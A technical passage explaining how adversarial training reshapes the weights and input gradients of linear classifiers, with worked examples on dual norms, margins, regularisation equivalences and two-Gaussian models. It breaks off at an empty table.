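# How adversarial training changes the input gradients of linear classifiers, and whether deep networks behave the same way

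## What do the input gradient and the margin of a linear classifier measure?

Adversarial training trains a classifier so that small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs do not alter its predictions. It grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that highly accurate image classifiers would mislabel pictures after changes too slight for a person to notice. How a classifier reacts to such changes depends on its input gradient, the derivative of its output with respect to its input. The gradient points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, so an attacker looking for a small change with a large effect usually starts from it.

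The input gradient of a linear classifier is the same vector at every input, so we can use algebra to derive exactly how adversarial training changes it. These results give us a baseline for deep neural networks. Their gradients vary from one input to the next, and the effect of adversarial training on them must largely be measured.

### The score, its gradient and the size of a change

A linear classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes a score:

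f(x) = w·x + b

The weight vector w holds one number for each entry of x, and the bias b is a single number. The product w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The classifier predicts class +1 when the score f(x) is positive and class −1 when it is negative. Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface perpendicular to w (a line when x has two entries). If y is the true label, +1 or −1, the prediction is correct when y·f(x) is positive.

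Adding a change δ to the input changes the score to w·(x + δ) + b, which equals f(x) + w·δ. The added term w·δ doesn't depend on x, so the same δ moves the score by the same amount everywhere, and the input gradient is w at every input. Many papers on neural networks plot the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of the score. For a linear classifier this makes little difference, because the loss gradient is always a multiple of w. With the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), it is −y·s·w, where s is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class, so only its length and sign vary with the example.

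How far an adversary can push the score depends on how we measure the size of a change. A norm measures the size of a vector. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. The change (0.3, −0.4) has size 0.5 in ℓ2, 0.7 in ℓ1 and 0.4 in ℓ∞. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size the adversary's change may have. An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε, whereas an ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes across all pixels to ε.

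For any choice of norm, the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of size one is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖∗. It is easy to find in all three cases:

- Under ℓ2, the best δ points along w, and the dual norm is the ℓ2 norm of w.
- Under ℓ∞, the best δ sets each entry to +1 or −1 to match the sign of the weight, and the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm of w.
- Under ℓ1, the best δ spends everything on the entry with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is the ℓ∞ norm of w.

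A change of size ε can therefore move the score by at most ε‖w‖∗. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, in the ℓ∞ case, an adversary can shift the score by εmn if w has n entries of average magnitude m. The shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the size of the change, measured in ℓ∞, stays at ε. They tested this on a logistic regression model (a linear classifier with the logistic loss) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. The images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the digits after this change.

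### The distance to the boundary

The dual norm also gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose the score f(x) is positive. To reach the boundary, a change δ must lower the score by f(x), so it needs w·δ = −f(x). A change of size ‖δ‖ can lower the score by at most ‖δ‖·‖w‖∗, a fact known as Hölder's inequality. Hence ‖δ‖ must be at least f(x)/‖w‖∗. The δ that attains the dual norm, with its sign reversed and its size set to this value, reaches the boundary exactly, so no larger change is necessary. With the same argument for negative scores, the distance is

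|w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗

The formula is older than research on adversarial examples. *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* (Audet, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) credits its first explicit use in linear classification to Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997), which sought the plane that minimises the total distance of the misclassified points. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applied the formula to attacks and gave the smallest change that moves an input to the boundary. In ℓ2 this change is −f(x)·w/‖w‖², a step along the weight vector, where ‖w‖ is the vector's Euclidean length. In ℓ∞ every entry changes by the same amount, |f(x)| divided by the ℓ1 norm of w, and the direction depends on the weights only through their signs.

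Take w = (3, 4), b = 0 and the input x = (2, 1), whose score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Distance | Smallest change | Boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) | (0.57, −0.43) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) | (2, −1.5) |

All three changes lower the score by exactly 10 and end at different points on the same line. How far each point is from the starting point depends on the norm used to measure the distance.

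For a correctly classified input, this distance is its margin. Some authors define the margin of a whole data set as the smallest value over its points, as *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) does with its "robustness margin". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a local robust radius for any classifier, linear or not, as the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. Networks lack the linear classifier's formula for this distance. Exact verification is computationally hard even for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units, and a failed attack does not prove that the prediction is robust, since a better search might have succeeded.

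The DeepFool algorithm estimates a network's distance to the decision boundary by applying the linear formula repeatedly. At each step, it approximates the network by the linear function with the same value and gradient at the current input, then moves to the nearest point on that function's boundary. It repeats this until the prediction changes. A linear classifier needs only one step, but a network may need several because its gradient changes from point to point. The result is an upper bound on the true distance, since a smaller change to the input might also change the prediction.

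### Direction and length

Multiplying both w and b by ten makes every score and the input gradient ten times larger, but no score changes sign, so every prediction stays the same. The distances also stay the same, because the numerator and denominator of the formula both grow tenfold. In the example, w becomes (30, 40), the score becomes 100 and the dual norm in ℓ2 becomes 50, so the distance is still 2. Audet and colleagues use this freedom to rescale to simplify their problem. They fix the dual norm of w at one, so the score itself is the distance.

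A small input gradient is therefore no evidence of robustness. Dividing w and b by a thousand shrinks the gradient of any linear classifier by the same factor without moving the boundary. Training can also lengthen the gradient considerably to reduce the loss, with no effect on what an adversary can do. The logistic loss of an example with y·f(x) = 1 is about 0.31, and multiplying w and b by ten cuts it to less than 0.0001. A fair comparison of two classifiers uses either the sensitivity direction, which is the gradient's direction regardless of its length, or normalised margins, which are scores divided by the dual norm of w.

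Changing the direction of w can change the margin in one norm but not in another. For example, the weight vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have ℓ2 length 5. With b = 0, both give the input (2, 1) a score of 10, so its ℓ2 margin is 2 under either classifier. Its ℓ∞ margin is 2 under (5, 0) but only 1.43 under (3, 4). Changing the bias moves the boundary along w, which increases the margins of one class and decreases those of the other.

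The usual measure of agreement between directions is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient w and a stated reference direction v:

w·v / (‖w‖ ‖v‖), with both lengths in ℓ2

The alignment of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) have an alignment of 0.6. The value depends on the reference vector, and authors choose different ones. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) compares each training point with the direction to which the network's outputs are most sensitive at that point, and averages the absolute value of the cosine. This average can be high even when those directions have a low alignment with another reference, such as the difference between the class averages.

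### Two ways to train, two ways to count errors

Standard training chooses w and b to minimise the average loss on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after each example has undergone its worst allowed change:

minimise over w and b: the average over examples of max { loss at (x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulated adversarial training for neural networks as a minimisation problem with a maximisation inside it. Each round of training searches for the input changes that most increase the current model's loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed examples. The search is approximate for a network but has an exact solution for a linear classifier, which reduces the problem to a single minimisation. When ε = 0, no change is allowed, so adversarial training becomes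 standard training, as *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) notes for logistic regression under ℓ∞ changes.

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. For a linear classifier, this is the share of inputs on the correct side of the boundary with a margin greater than ε. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Neither accuracy depends on the length of w, although the training losses do.

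### Two Gaussian classes

Comparing directions exactly requires knowing the distribution of the inputs. The standard test case has two equally likely classes. Inputs of class +1 follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ, inputs of class −1 follow one with mean −μ, and both share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) introduced this model to the study of robustness, in a version with equal, independent noise in every coordinate. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) allows any covariance, and the covariance matters a good deal for the direction of w.

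By symmetry the bias can be zero. The quantity y·(w·x), positive when the prediction is correct, then has a Gaussian distribution with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, one gets

standard accuracy = Φ( w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) )

The adversary lowers y·(w·x) by ε‖w‖∗ on every input, so

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw) )

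*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) derives both error rates this way for equal, independent noise and ℓ∞ changes. Multiplying w by a positive constant does not change either fraction, so both error rates depend only on the direction of w.

Two directions are useful for reference. The mean-difference direction, μ, points from one class mean to the other. The Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹μ, has the highest standard accuracy of any classifier for these data, linear or not. The linear case can be shown by rescaling the inputs so that the noise is equal in all directions. The best weight vector then points at the rescaled mean, and undoing the rescaling gives Σ⁻¹μ. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) gives the error rate of this classifier as 1 − Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)). With unlimited data, standard training with the logistic loss also finds the Fisher direction,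 because the log-odds between the classes under this model are exactly 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x.

When the coordinates vary independently, the Fisher direction divides each entry of μ by the variance of that coordinate, so a weak but consistent signal can receive more weight than a strong but noisy one. The Fisher direction points the same way as μ only if Σ stretches μ without turning it. To express this condition, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, counts the distinct eigenvalues of Σ (its stretching factors) along whose directions μ has a component. The two directions agree exactly when this count is one.

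The Fisher direction and the mean-difference direction can be far apart. Suppose the class mean is μ = (2, 0.5) and the noise is independent, with standard deviation 1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The Fisher direction is then (2, 12.5), which relies heavily on the second coordinate, and its alignment with μ is only 0.39. Its standard accuracy is 99.9%, against 98.3% for the mean-difference direction. But if an adversary has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, enough to cancel the whole class mean in the second coordinate, the Fisher direction has a robust accuracy of 89.0%, against 94.6% for the mean-difference direction.

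Which direction is better therefore depends on whether an adversary is present. Adversarial training can produce either of these two directions or another one, and the result may depend on the norm, the budget and the covariance. Under what conditions does it produce a different direction from standard training?

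## What does adversarial training change in the objective of a linear model?

For a linear classifier, the adversarial training objective differs from the standard one only in that it contains the term ε‖w‖∗, the most that an adversary can lower a score. Any difference between the standard and robust directions comes from this term.

### The worst-case loss in closed form

Most classification losses have the form g(y·f(x)), where g never rises as its argument grows. The logistic loss uses g(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)). The hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, uses g(z) = max(0, 1 − z). The worst-case loss follows in four steps:

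1. A change δ turns y·f(x) into y·f(x) + y·(w·δ).
2. Since g never rises, the adversary does the most damage by making y·(w·δ) as small as possible.
3. By the definition of the dual norm, the smallest value of y·(w·δ) within the budget is −ε‖w‖∗ for either label.
4. The worst-case loss is therefore g(y·f(x) − ε‖w‖∗).

The adversarial perturbation lowers every example's score by the same amount, however easy or hard the example is. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version of this result for convex losses, which also covers regression.

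With the logistic loss and ℓ∞ changes, adversarial training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x) + ε‖w‖₁))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this objective in 2014, but their printed formula mistakenly has the label also multiply ε‖w‖₁, which would reward large weights on examples of class −1. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor corrected the error in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018). The corrected form is still used, for instance in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*.

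The worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation is −εy·sign(w), which is the same for all examples of a class. Adversarial training is therefore equivalent to standard training with each class shifted towards the other, where the shift is recomputed whenever w changes. If g is convex, the new objective is too, so every local minimum is global. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses this convexity to build fast solvers for linear models. The equivalent problem for a deep network is not convex.

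### Why many small weights are expensive

Goodfellow and colleagues could defeat a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 because each image has 784 pixels. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 that uses a single pixel has an ℓ1 norm of 1, so the adversary can move the score by 0.25. If the same length is spread evenly over all the pixels, each weight is 1/28, but the ℓ1 norm is 784/28 = 28, so the adversary can move the score by 7.

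Random noise changes the score far less than an adversarial perturbation does. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 in each pixel typically moves the score by about 0.25 for either weight vector, because most of the contributions cancel. The adversary matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so nothing cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are fragile because they are nearly linear.

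The same growth with dimension appears in generalisation theory, which bounds the gap between training and test performance. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) studies Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of classifiers can fit random labels. For linear classifiers whose weights have a limited ℓ2 norm, an ℓ∞ adversary increases this measure by a term that grows with ε√(d/n), where d is the number of input entries and n is the number of training examples. Limiting the ℓ1 norm instead removes d from that term.

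### Inside the loss or outside it

Weight decay, the usual way to keep weights small, adds a multiple λ of a norm of w, or of its square, to the average loss. The adversarial term ε‖w‖∗ is also a multiple of a norm of w, but it is inside the loss function. The table compares the two for the logistic loss when ε‖w‖∗ and λ‖w‖∗ both equal 1.

| y·f(x) | Standard loss | Adversarial loss | Added by the adversary | Added by the penalty |
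|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.018 | 5.007 | 0.989 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.620 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.186 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 1 |

If ‖w‖∗ grows slightly while the scores stay fixed, the adversarial loss of an example rises at the rate ε·s, where s is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class after the attack. This rate is almost ε for a badly misclassified example and close to zero for an example with a score of 6. For small ε, the objective is roughly the standard loss plus ε‖w‖∗ times the average s. Since s is always below 1, a penalty λ‖w‖∗ with λ = ε adds more to the loss of every example than the attack does.

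Goodfellow and colleagues therefore called ℓ1 weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training. When they trained maxout networks, a type of neural network, on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, whereas an ℓ1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%, and smaller penalties brought no benefit. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reports better results with weight decay. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.1 in a small convolutional network cut the test error on digits from 1.6% to 1.2% and made the network somewhat harder to fool.

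How far the adversarial term fades depends on the margins. Let D be the signed distance from an input to the decision boundary, positive on the correct side. Then y·f(x) = ‖w‖∗·D, and the adversarial loss becomes

g(‖w‖∗·(D − ε))

Galloway and colleagues used the ℓ2 version of this formula to separate the two methods. Adversarial training subtracts ε from each example's distance D, while weight decay limits ‖w‖∗, which determines how steeply the loss changes with distance. A longer weight vector increases an example's loss if D is less than ε. If D is greater than ε, it reduces the loss, and the adversary's contribution fades. When D is greater than ε for every example, which requires separable data, the weights can grow without limit.

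Galloway and colleagues objected that the term rarely fades in practice, because a model can make confident correct predictions after an attack only when ε is small. In their runs with ε = 0.25, the loss stayed in its steep region for much of training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that the term might not fade and that adversarial training makes an underfitting model worse. The formula supports both observations, because the term fades on examples with a margin above ε and persists on the rest.

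If the adversary's budget ε is large enough, the optimal linear model ignores its input. For the logistic loss and two classes of equal size, w = 0 is optimal exactly when ε is at least half the distance between the class averages, measured in the adversary's norm. The adversary can then move both averages to the same point. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the averages differ by at most 1 in any pixel, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is always enough to make w = 0 optimal. Galloway and colleagues found that training became unstable and failed when they raised ε to 0.5.

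They also repeated the experiment on 3s and 7s with several ways of training the linear classifier:

| Training | Error on clean images | Error under attack, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 penalty of 0.05, starting from the difference between class averages | 4% | 59% |
| ℓ2 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| ℓ1 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
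| Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

At the same clean error, adversarial training gave the best protection against the attack used in training. Galloway and colleagues still preferred weight decay (an ℓ2 penalty). They reduced the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to chance by setting a few pixels to 1 where its weights were most extreme, while the classifier trained with weight decay held up reasonably well against both attacks. The comparison covers a single easy task, but the result is consistent with the objective, which contains only the dual norm of the attack used in training.

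### What the objective implies for the direction

At the optimum, the gradient of the objective with respect to w is zero. For ℓ2 changes, and provided that the optimal w is finite and not zero, this means that w points in the same direction as

Σᵢ sᵢ·yᵢ·xᵢ

This is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by its s, the probability of the wrong class after the attack. Inputs that the classifier gets wrong or nearly gets wrong under attack get the largest weights. An ℓ2 penalty leads to the same formula, except that each s comes from the unperturbed score, so the two methods build w from the same inputs with different weights.

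As ε approaches the value at which w = 0 becomes optimal, the scores shrink and every s approaches one half. For classes of equal size, the sum then points along the difference between the class averages. A large ℓ2 budget therefore turns w towards this direction, as does strong ℓ2 weight decay.

When Galloway and colleagues trained for a long time with an ℓ2 penalty (weight decay), the weights were approximately the average 3 minus the average 7. Setting the weights to this difference, with no further training, already lowered the error under attack from 99% to about 60%, with a clean error of 5.2%.

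### When a penalty describes an adversary exactly

Some penalties outside the loss do correspond exactly to an adversary, but usually one with a different budget. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) considered an adversary that divides a single budget c among all the training examples. They proved that if no hyperplane separates the classes, the worst total hinge loss is the standard total plus c‖w‖∗. Minimising this sum gives a support vector machine with a norm penalty.

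The proof uses the fact that the hinge loss is flat for scores above 1 and has a constant slope below. If the data are not separable, every classifier misclassifies at least one example. The adversary can use the whole budget on that example and raise the loss by ‖w‖∗ per unit, and no other allocation does better. If the data are separable, the adversary may have to use some of the budget to cross the flat part, where the loss does not rise, so the penalised objective is only an upper bound.

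Suppose three examples have y·f(x) equal to −1, 0.5 and 3, and ‖w‖∗ = 2. Their hinge losses are 2, 0.5 and 0, for a total of 2.5. An adversary with a shared budget of 0.5 uses it all on the first example and raises the total to 3.5. In adversarial training, each example has its own budget of 0.5, and the total becomes 3 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5. The third example still has zero loss because its y·f(x) remains above 1 after the attack.

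Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too conservative for ordinary noise, which rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once. They pointed to earlier experiments in which norm-regularised classifiers often did better under such noise than classifiers with separate budgets. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) also obtains a dual-norm penalty outside the loss, for several regression losses. Its adversary shifts the whole data distribution, subject to a limit based on how far probability mass moves.

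With a separate budget for each example, the adversarial term can be moved outside the loss unchanged if the loss is equally steep everywhere. Absolute error in regression, where y is a number to predict, has this property. The adversary can increase |y − f(x)| by exactly ε‖w‖∗ however large the error already is, so the worst-case average is the ordinary average plus ε‖w‖∗. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) establishes this equivalence for absolute error and for the largest error over the data set.

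The lasso, a form of linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, corresponds to another budget. In *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008), the adversary may change each feature's values, taken as a vector across all the examples, by a Euclidean distance of up to c. In the worst case, it shifts every feature along the vector of prediction errors, which lengthens that vector by exactly c‖w‖₁. Minimising the original length plus c‖w‖₁ gives the square-root lasso, which has the same solutions as the ordinary lasso once the coefficient is adjusted. This adversary has a separate budget for each feature (a column of the data table), whereas in adversarial training it has one for each example (a row).

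### Squared error and the threshold in ε

With squared error and no bias, the worst-case loss of an example is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)² = (y − w·x)² + 2ε‖w‖∗·|y − w·x| + ε²‖w‖∗²

The middle term shrinks as the fit improves, but the last one remains even when the prediction is perfect. In classification, by contrast, an example far on the correct side of the decision boundary adds almost nothing to the loss.

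When there are more weights than training examples, many weight vectors interpolate the data, meaning that they fit every target exactly. The middle term affects which of these adversarial training selects. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) proved that a small positive ε is enough to select the one with the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm, and the lasso reach their minimum-norm solutions only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero.

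Their 2023 paper gives the exact threshold, for training inputs that are linearly independent. The minimum-norm interpolating solution is optimal if and only if

0 < ε ≤ 1 / (n·a)

Here a is the largest rate at which the minimum norm falls when one target is relaxed. A small error r on one example adds about 2ε‖w‖∗·r/n to the objective through the middle term. It also lowers the norm by at most a·r, and so lowers the objective by at most about 2ε²‖w‖∗·a·r. The exact fit remains optimal as long as the increase is at least as large as the decrease, which gives the threshold.

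For example, take the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the targets 3 and 4, and ℓ2 changes to the inputs. The minimum-norm interpolating solution is w = (3, 4, 0), with length 5. Relaxing the second target reduces this length fastest, at a rate of 4/5, so the threshold is 1/(2·0.8) = 0.625. Adversarial training returns exactly (3, 4, 0) for any budget up to this threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues also derived the budget from which w = 0 is optimal, which is 5/7 ≈ 0.71 here. Between these two budgets, the solution goes from an exact fit to zero. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.01 gives (2.94, 3.92, 0), and it does not fit the targets exactly for any positive penalty.

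Simulations with 60 examples and 200 features confirmed the abrupt transition, with the training error dropping to zero at the predicted threshold. At larger budgets, adversarial training can closely resemble ordinary regularisation. On medical data from 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ training and the lasso produced almost identical weights over a range of penalties.

The match is provably exact when the inputs are centred, the targets are positive and the weights are small enough. No prediction then exceeds its target, so the average absolute error equals the average target and does not depend on w. This makes the middle term a constant multiple of ‖w‖∗, which is the lasso penalty for ℓ∞ changes. For ℓ2 changes, the solution matches that of ridge regression with a suitable penalty.

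The middle term also makes the budget easier to choose than a lasso penalty. The right lasso penalty grows with the noise in the targets, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the prediction errors multiply the norm, so noisier data automatically increase the penalty on the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that an ℓ∞ budget proportional to √(log d / n) gives an error bound comparable to that of a lasso tuned to a known noise level. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, showed that when few true weights are nonzero, ℓ∞ training attains the best possible rate of prediction error up to a logarithmic factor.

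Tests on real data support this. In their 2024 work on solvers, Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. Adversarial training with the default budget explained 35% of the variance, against 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extended the closed form to kernel methods, which fit a linear model to transformed inputs. The adversary changes the transformed features instead of the inputs, which keeps the worst case exactly solvable. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the loss from input changes of a corresponding size. Training with the default budget often performed about as well as kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

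A minimum-norm solution protects against an adversary only if it minimizes the norm that determines how much the attack can change the prediction. For an ℓ∞ adversary, that is the ℓ1 norm, which can still be large in the interpolating solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) derived conditions under which adding features drives the ordinary test error to zero while the error under attack grows without limit.

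## Why does a standard classifier rely on directions that are cheap to perturb?

For two Gaussian classes, standard training finds the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹μ. An independent coordinate i with variance σᵢ² gets the weight μᵢ/σᵢ², so even a small difference between the classes can get a large weight if the coordinate varies little. But if the adversary is limited only by the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, it can shift any coordinate by the same amount, whatever its variance, so a small perturbation is enough to cancel a small difference.

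Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. In both coordinates the class mean is one standard deviation from zero, so a classifier that uses either coordinate alone has a standard accuracy of 84.1%. The Fisher direction, (1, 10), combines them and reaches 92.1%. An input at the mean of class +1 gets a score of 2, with each coordinate contributing 1. To cancel that contribution, the adversary has to move the first coordinate by 1 but the second by only 0.1. A change of 0.2 moves the second coordinate from its mean for one class to its mean for the other.

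Coordinate i contributes μᵢ²/σᵢ² to the score at the class mean, and a change of size μᵢ removes this contribution. The adversary therefore lowers the score by μᵢ/σᵢ² per unit of distance, which is the coordinate's Fisher weight. So the classifier gives the largest weights to the coordinates where a perturbation of a given size lowers the score most.

If perturbations can have an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.1, the worst attack on the Fisher direction changes almost only the second coordinate and lowers every score by 1.005, which leaves a robust accuracy of 75.9%. The mean-difference direction has a lower standard accuracy (84.4%) but a higher robust accuracy (81.8%).

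### Useful features that an adversary can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) called patterns like the second coordinate non-robust features. They define a feature as any function of the input, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if its average product with the label is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if the worst allowed changes to the input make this average negative.

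For a linear feature a·x, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the average under attack:

correlation with the label − ε‖a‖∗ / (typical size of a·x)

A coordinate's typical size is its root mean square over all inputs. Both coordinates in the example have a correlation of 0.71 with the label. A budget of 0.1 lowers the first correlation by 0.07, to 0.64, and the second by 0.71, to zero. Any larger budget makes the second correlation negative.

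Goh also looked for such features in photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images. He tested the data's singular vectors, a set of perpendicular patterns ordered by how strongly the images vary along them. The fine-grained patterns were less useful and less robust, and no single pattern was both clearly useful and fragile. He could construct a pattern that was both by adding up many fragile patterns, each weakly related to the label.

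He could also construct a useful non-robust feature by mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. All the mixture's predictive power then comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such mixtures, but argued that their image experiments rule them out as an explanation of their results.

Adding a useless direction to a linear classifier's weight vector tilts the decision boundary. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) measures vulnerability by the angle between the weight vector and the mean-difference direction. It shows that a tilt along a direction of low variance hardly affects classification, as long as this angle stays well below 90°.

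For instance, let μ = (1, 0), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Tilting the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 5) leaves standard accuracy at 84.1%, but cuts robust accuracy from 81.6% to 68.8% under ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 0.1. With unlimited data, standard training would not produce this tilt, because the Fisher weight on the second coordinate is zero. But the tilt barely affects standard accuracy, so training on a small sample could produce one by chance. In the earlier example, by contrast, the Fisher direction's reliance on the second coordinate raises accuracy, and more data will not remove it.

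### The best direction under attack

The most robust classifier for two Gaussian classes has the weight vector

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z\*)

Here z\* is the allowed change that brings the class mean closest to zero, with distance measured relative to the noise. It minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. The formula holds for any norm. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved the result in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), and Dan and colleagues put it in this form.

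The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the adversary shifts every input of class +1 by −z and every input of class −1 by +z. The inputs then follow two Gaussians with means ±(μ − z) and the original covariance. No classifier of any kind can label them with an accuracy above Φ(√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))). The adversary makes this ceiling as low as possible by choosing z = z\*.
2. The vector w is the Fisher direction of the shifted classes, so it reaches the ceiling against this particular attack. Because z\* is the closest allowed point to μ, no other allowed z gives a larger value of w·z. The shift by z\* is therefore the worst attack on w, and the robust accuracy of w equals the ceiling.

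A linear classifier is thus optimal even among nonlinear ones. Bhagoji and colleagues derived the ceiling from an argument that applies to any two classes. If the adversary can move an input from each class to the same point, no classifier can label both correctly. Matching as many such pairs as possible gives a lower bound on any classifier's error.

In the example with μ = (1, 0.1), a budget of 0.1 gives z\* ≈ (0.053, 0.085). The adversary cancels 5% of the first mean and 85% of the second, leaving (0.947, 0.015). Dividing by the variances gives w ≈ (0.947, 1.517), which points along (1, 1.60). The angle between w and μ is 52.3°, compared with 78.6° for the Fisher direction. The classifier with weights w has a standard accuracy of 87.4% and a robust accuracy of 83.1%.

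When ε = 0, z\* is zero and the formula gives the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹μ. Dan and colleagues write the rule for this case as the sign of μ·x, which is correct only when the Fisher direction is the same as the mean-difference direction, μ.

Two classification problems can allow the same standard accuracy but different robust accuracies. A single coordinate with mean 1.414 and variance 1 allows a standard accuracy of 92.1%, the same as in the two-coordinate example. Under a budget of 0.1, however, its best robust accuracy is 90.6%, compared with 83.1% in the two-coordinate example. Dan and colleagues therefore replace the usual signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the separation of the class means relative to the noise, with the separation that remains after the shift by z\*.

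### The ridge form for ℓ2 changes

For an ℓ2 budget smaller than the length of μ, the best z\* uses the whole budget. At that point, the gradient of the squared distance must be perpendicular to the surface of the ℓ2 ball. The gradient is a negative multiple of Σ⁻¹(μ − z\*), which is w, and the perpendicular to the ball at z\* points along z\* itself. Hence z\* = c·w for some positive number c. Substituting this into Σw = μ − z\* gives (Σ + cI)w = μ, where I is the identity matrix, so

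w = (Σ + cI)⁻¹μ, with c chosen so that c‖w‖ = ε

Kumano gives the same equation, with the budget written as ε√d. Each coordinate of c·w equals μᵢ·c/(σᵢ² + c), which goes from 0 towards μᵢ as c increases, so each budget below ‖μ‖ corresponds to exactly one c, and c increases with the budget. As the budget approaches ‖μ‖, c grows without limit and w turns towards μ. Once the budget reaches ‖μ‖, no classifier does better than chance.

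Adding c to every variance is the same adjustment that ridge regression makes, and it increases small variances by a much larger proportion than large ones. The resulting direction is also the Fisher direction for inputs with independent Gaussian noise of variance c added to every coordinate. At ε = 0.1, c is about 0.056, so the adversary changes the best direction as much as random noise with a standard deviation of 0.24 per coordinate would.

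The table follows the example across four budgets.

| ε | Best direction | Angle with μ | Its standard accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, Fisher direction | Robust accuracy, mean-difference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
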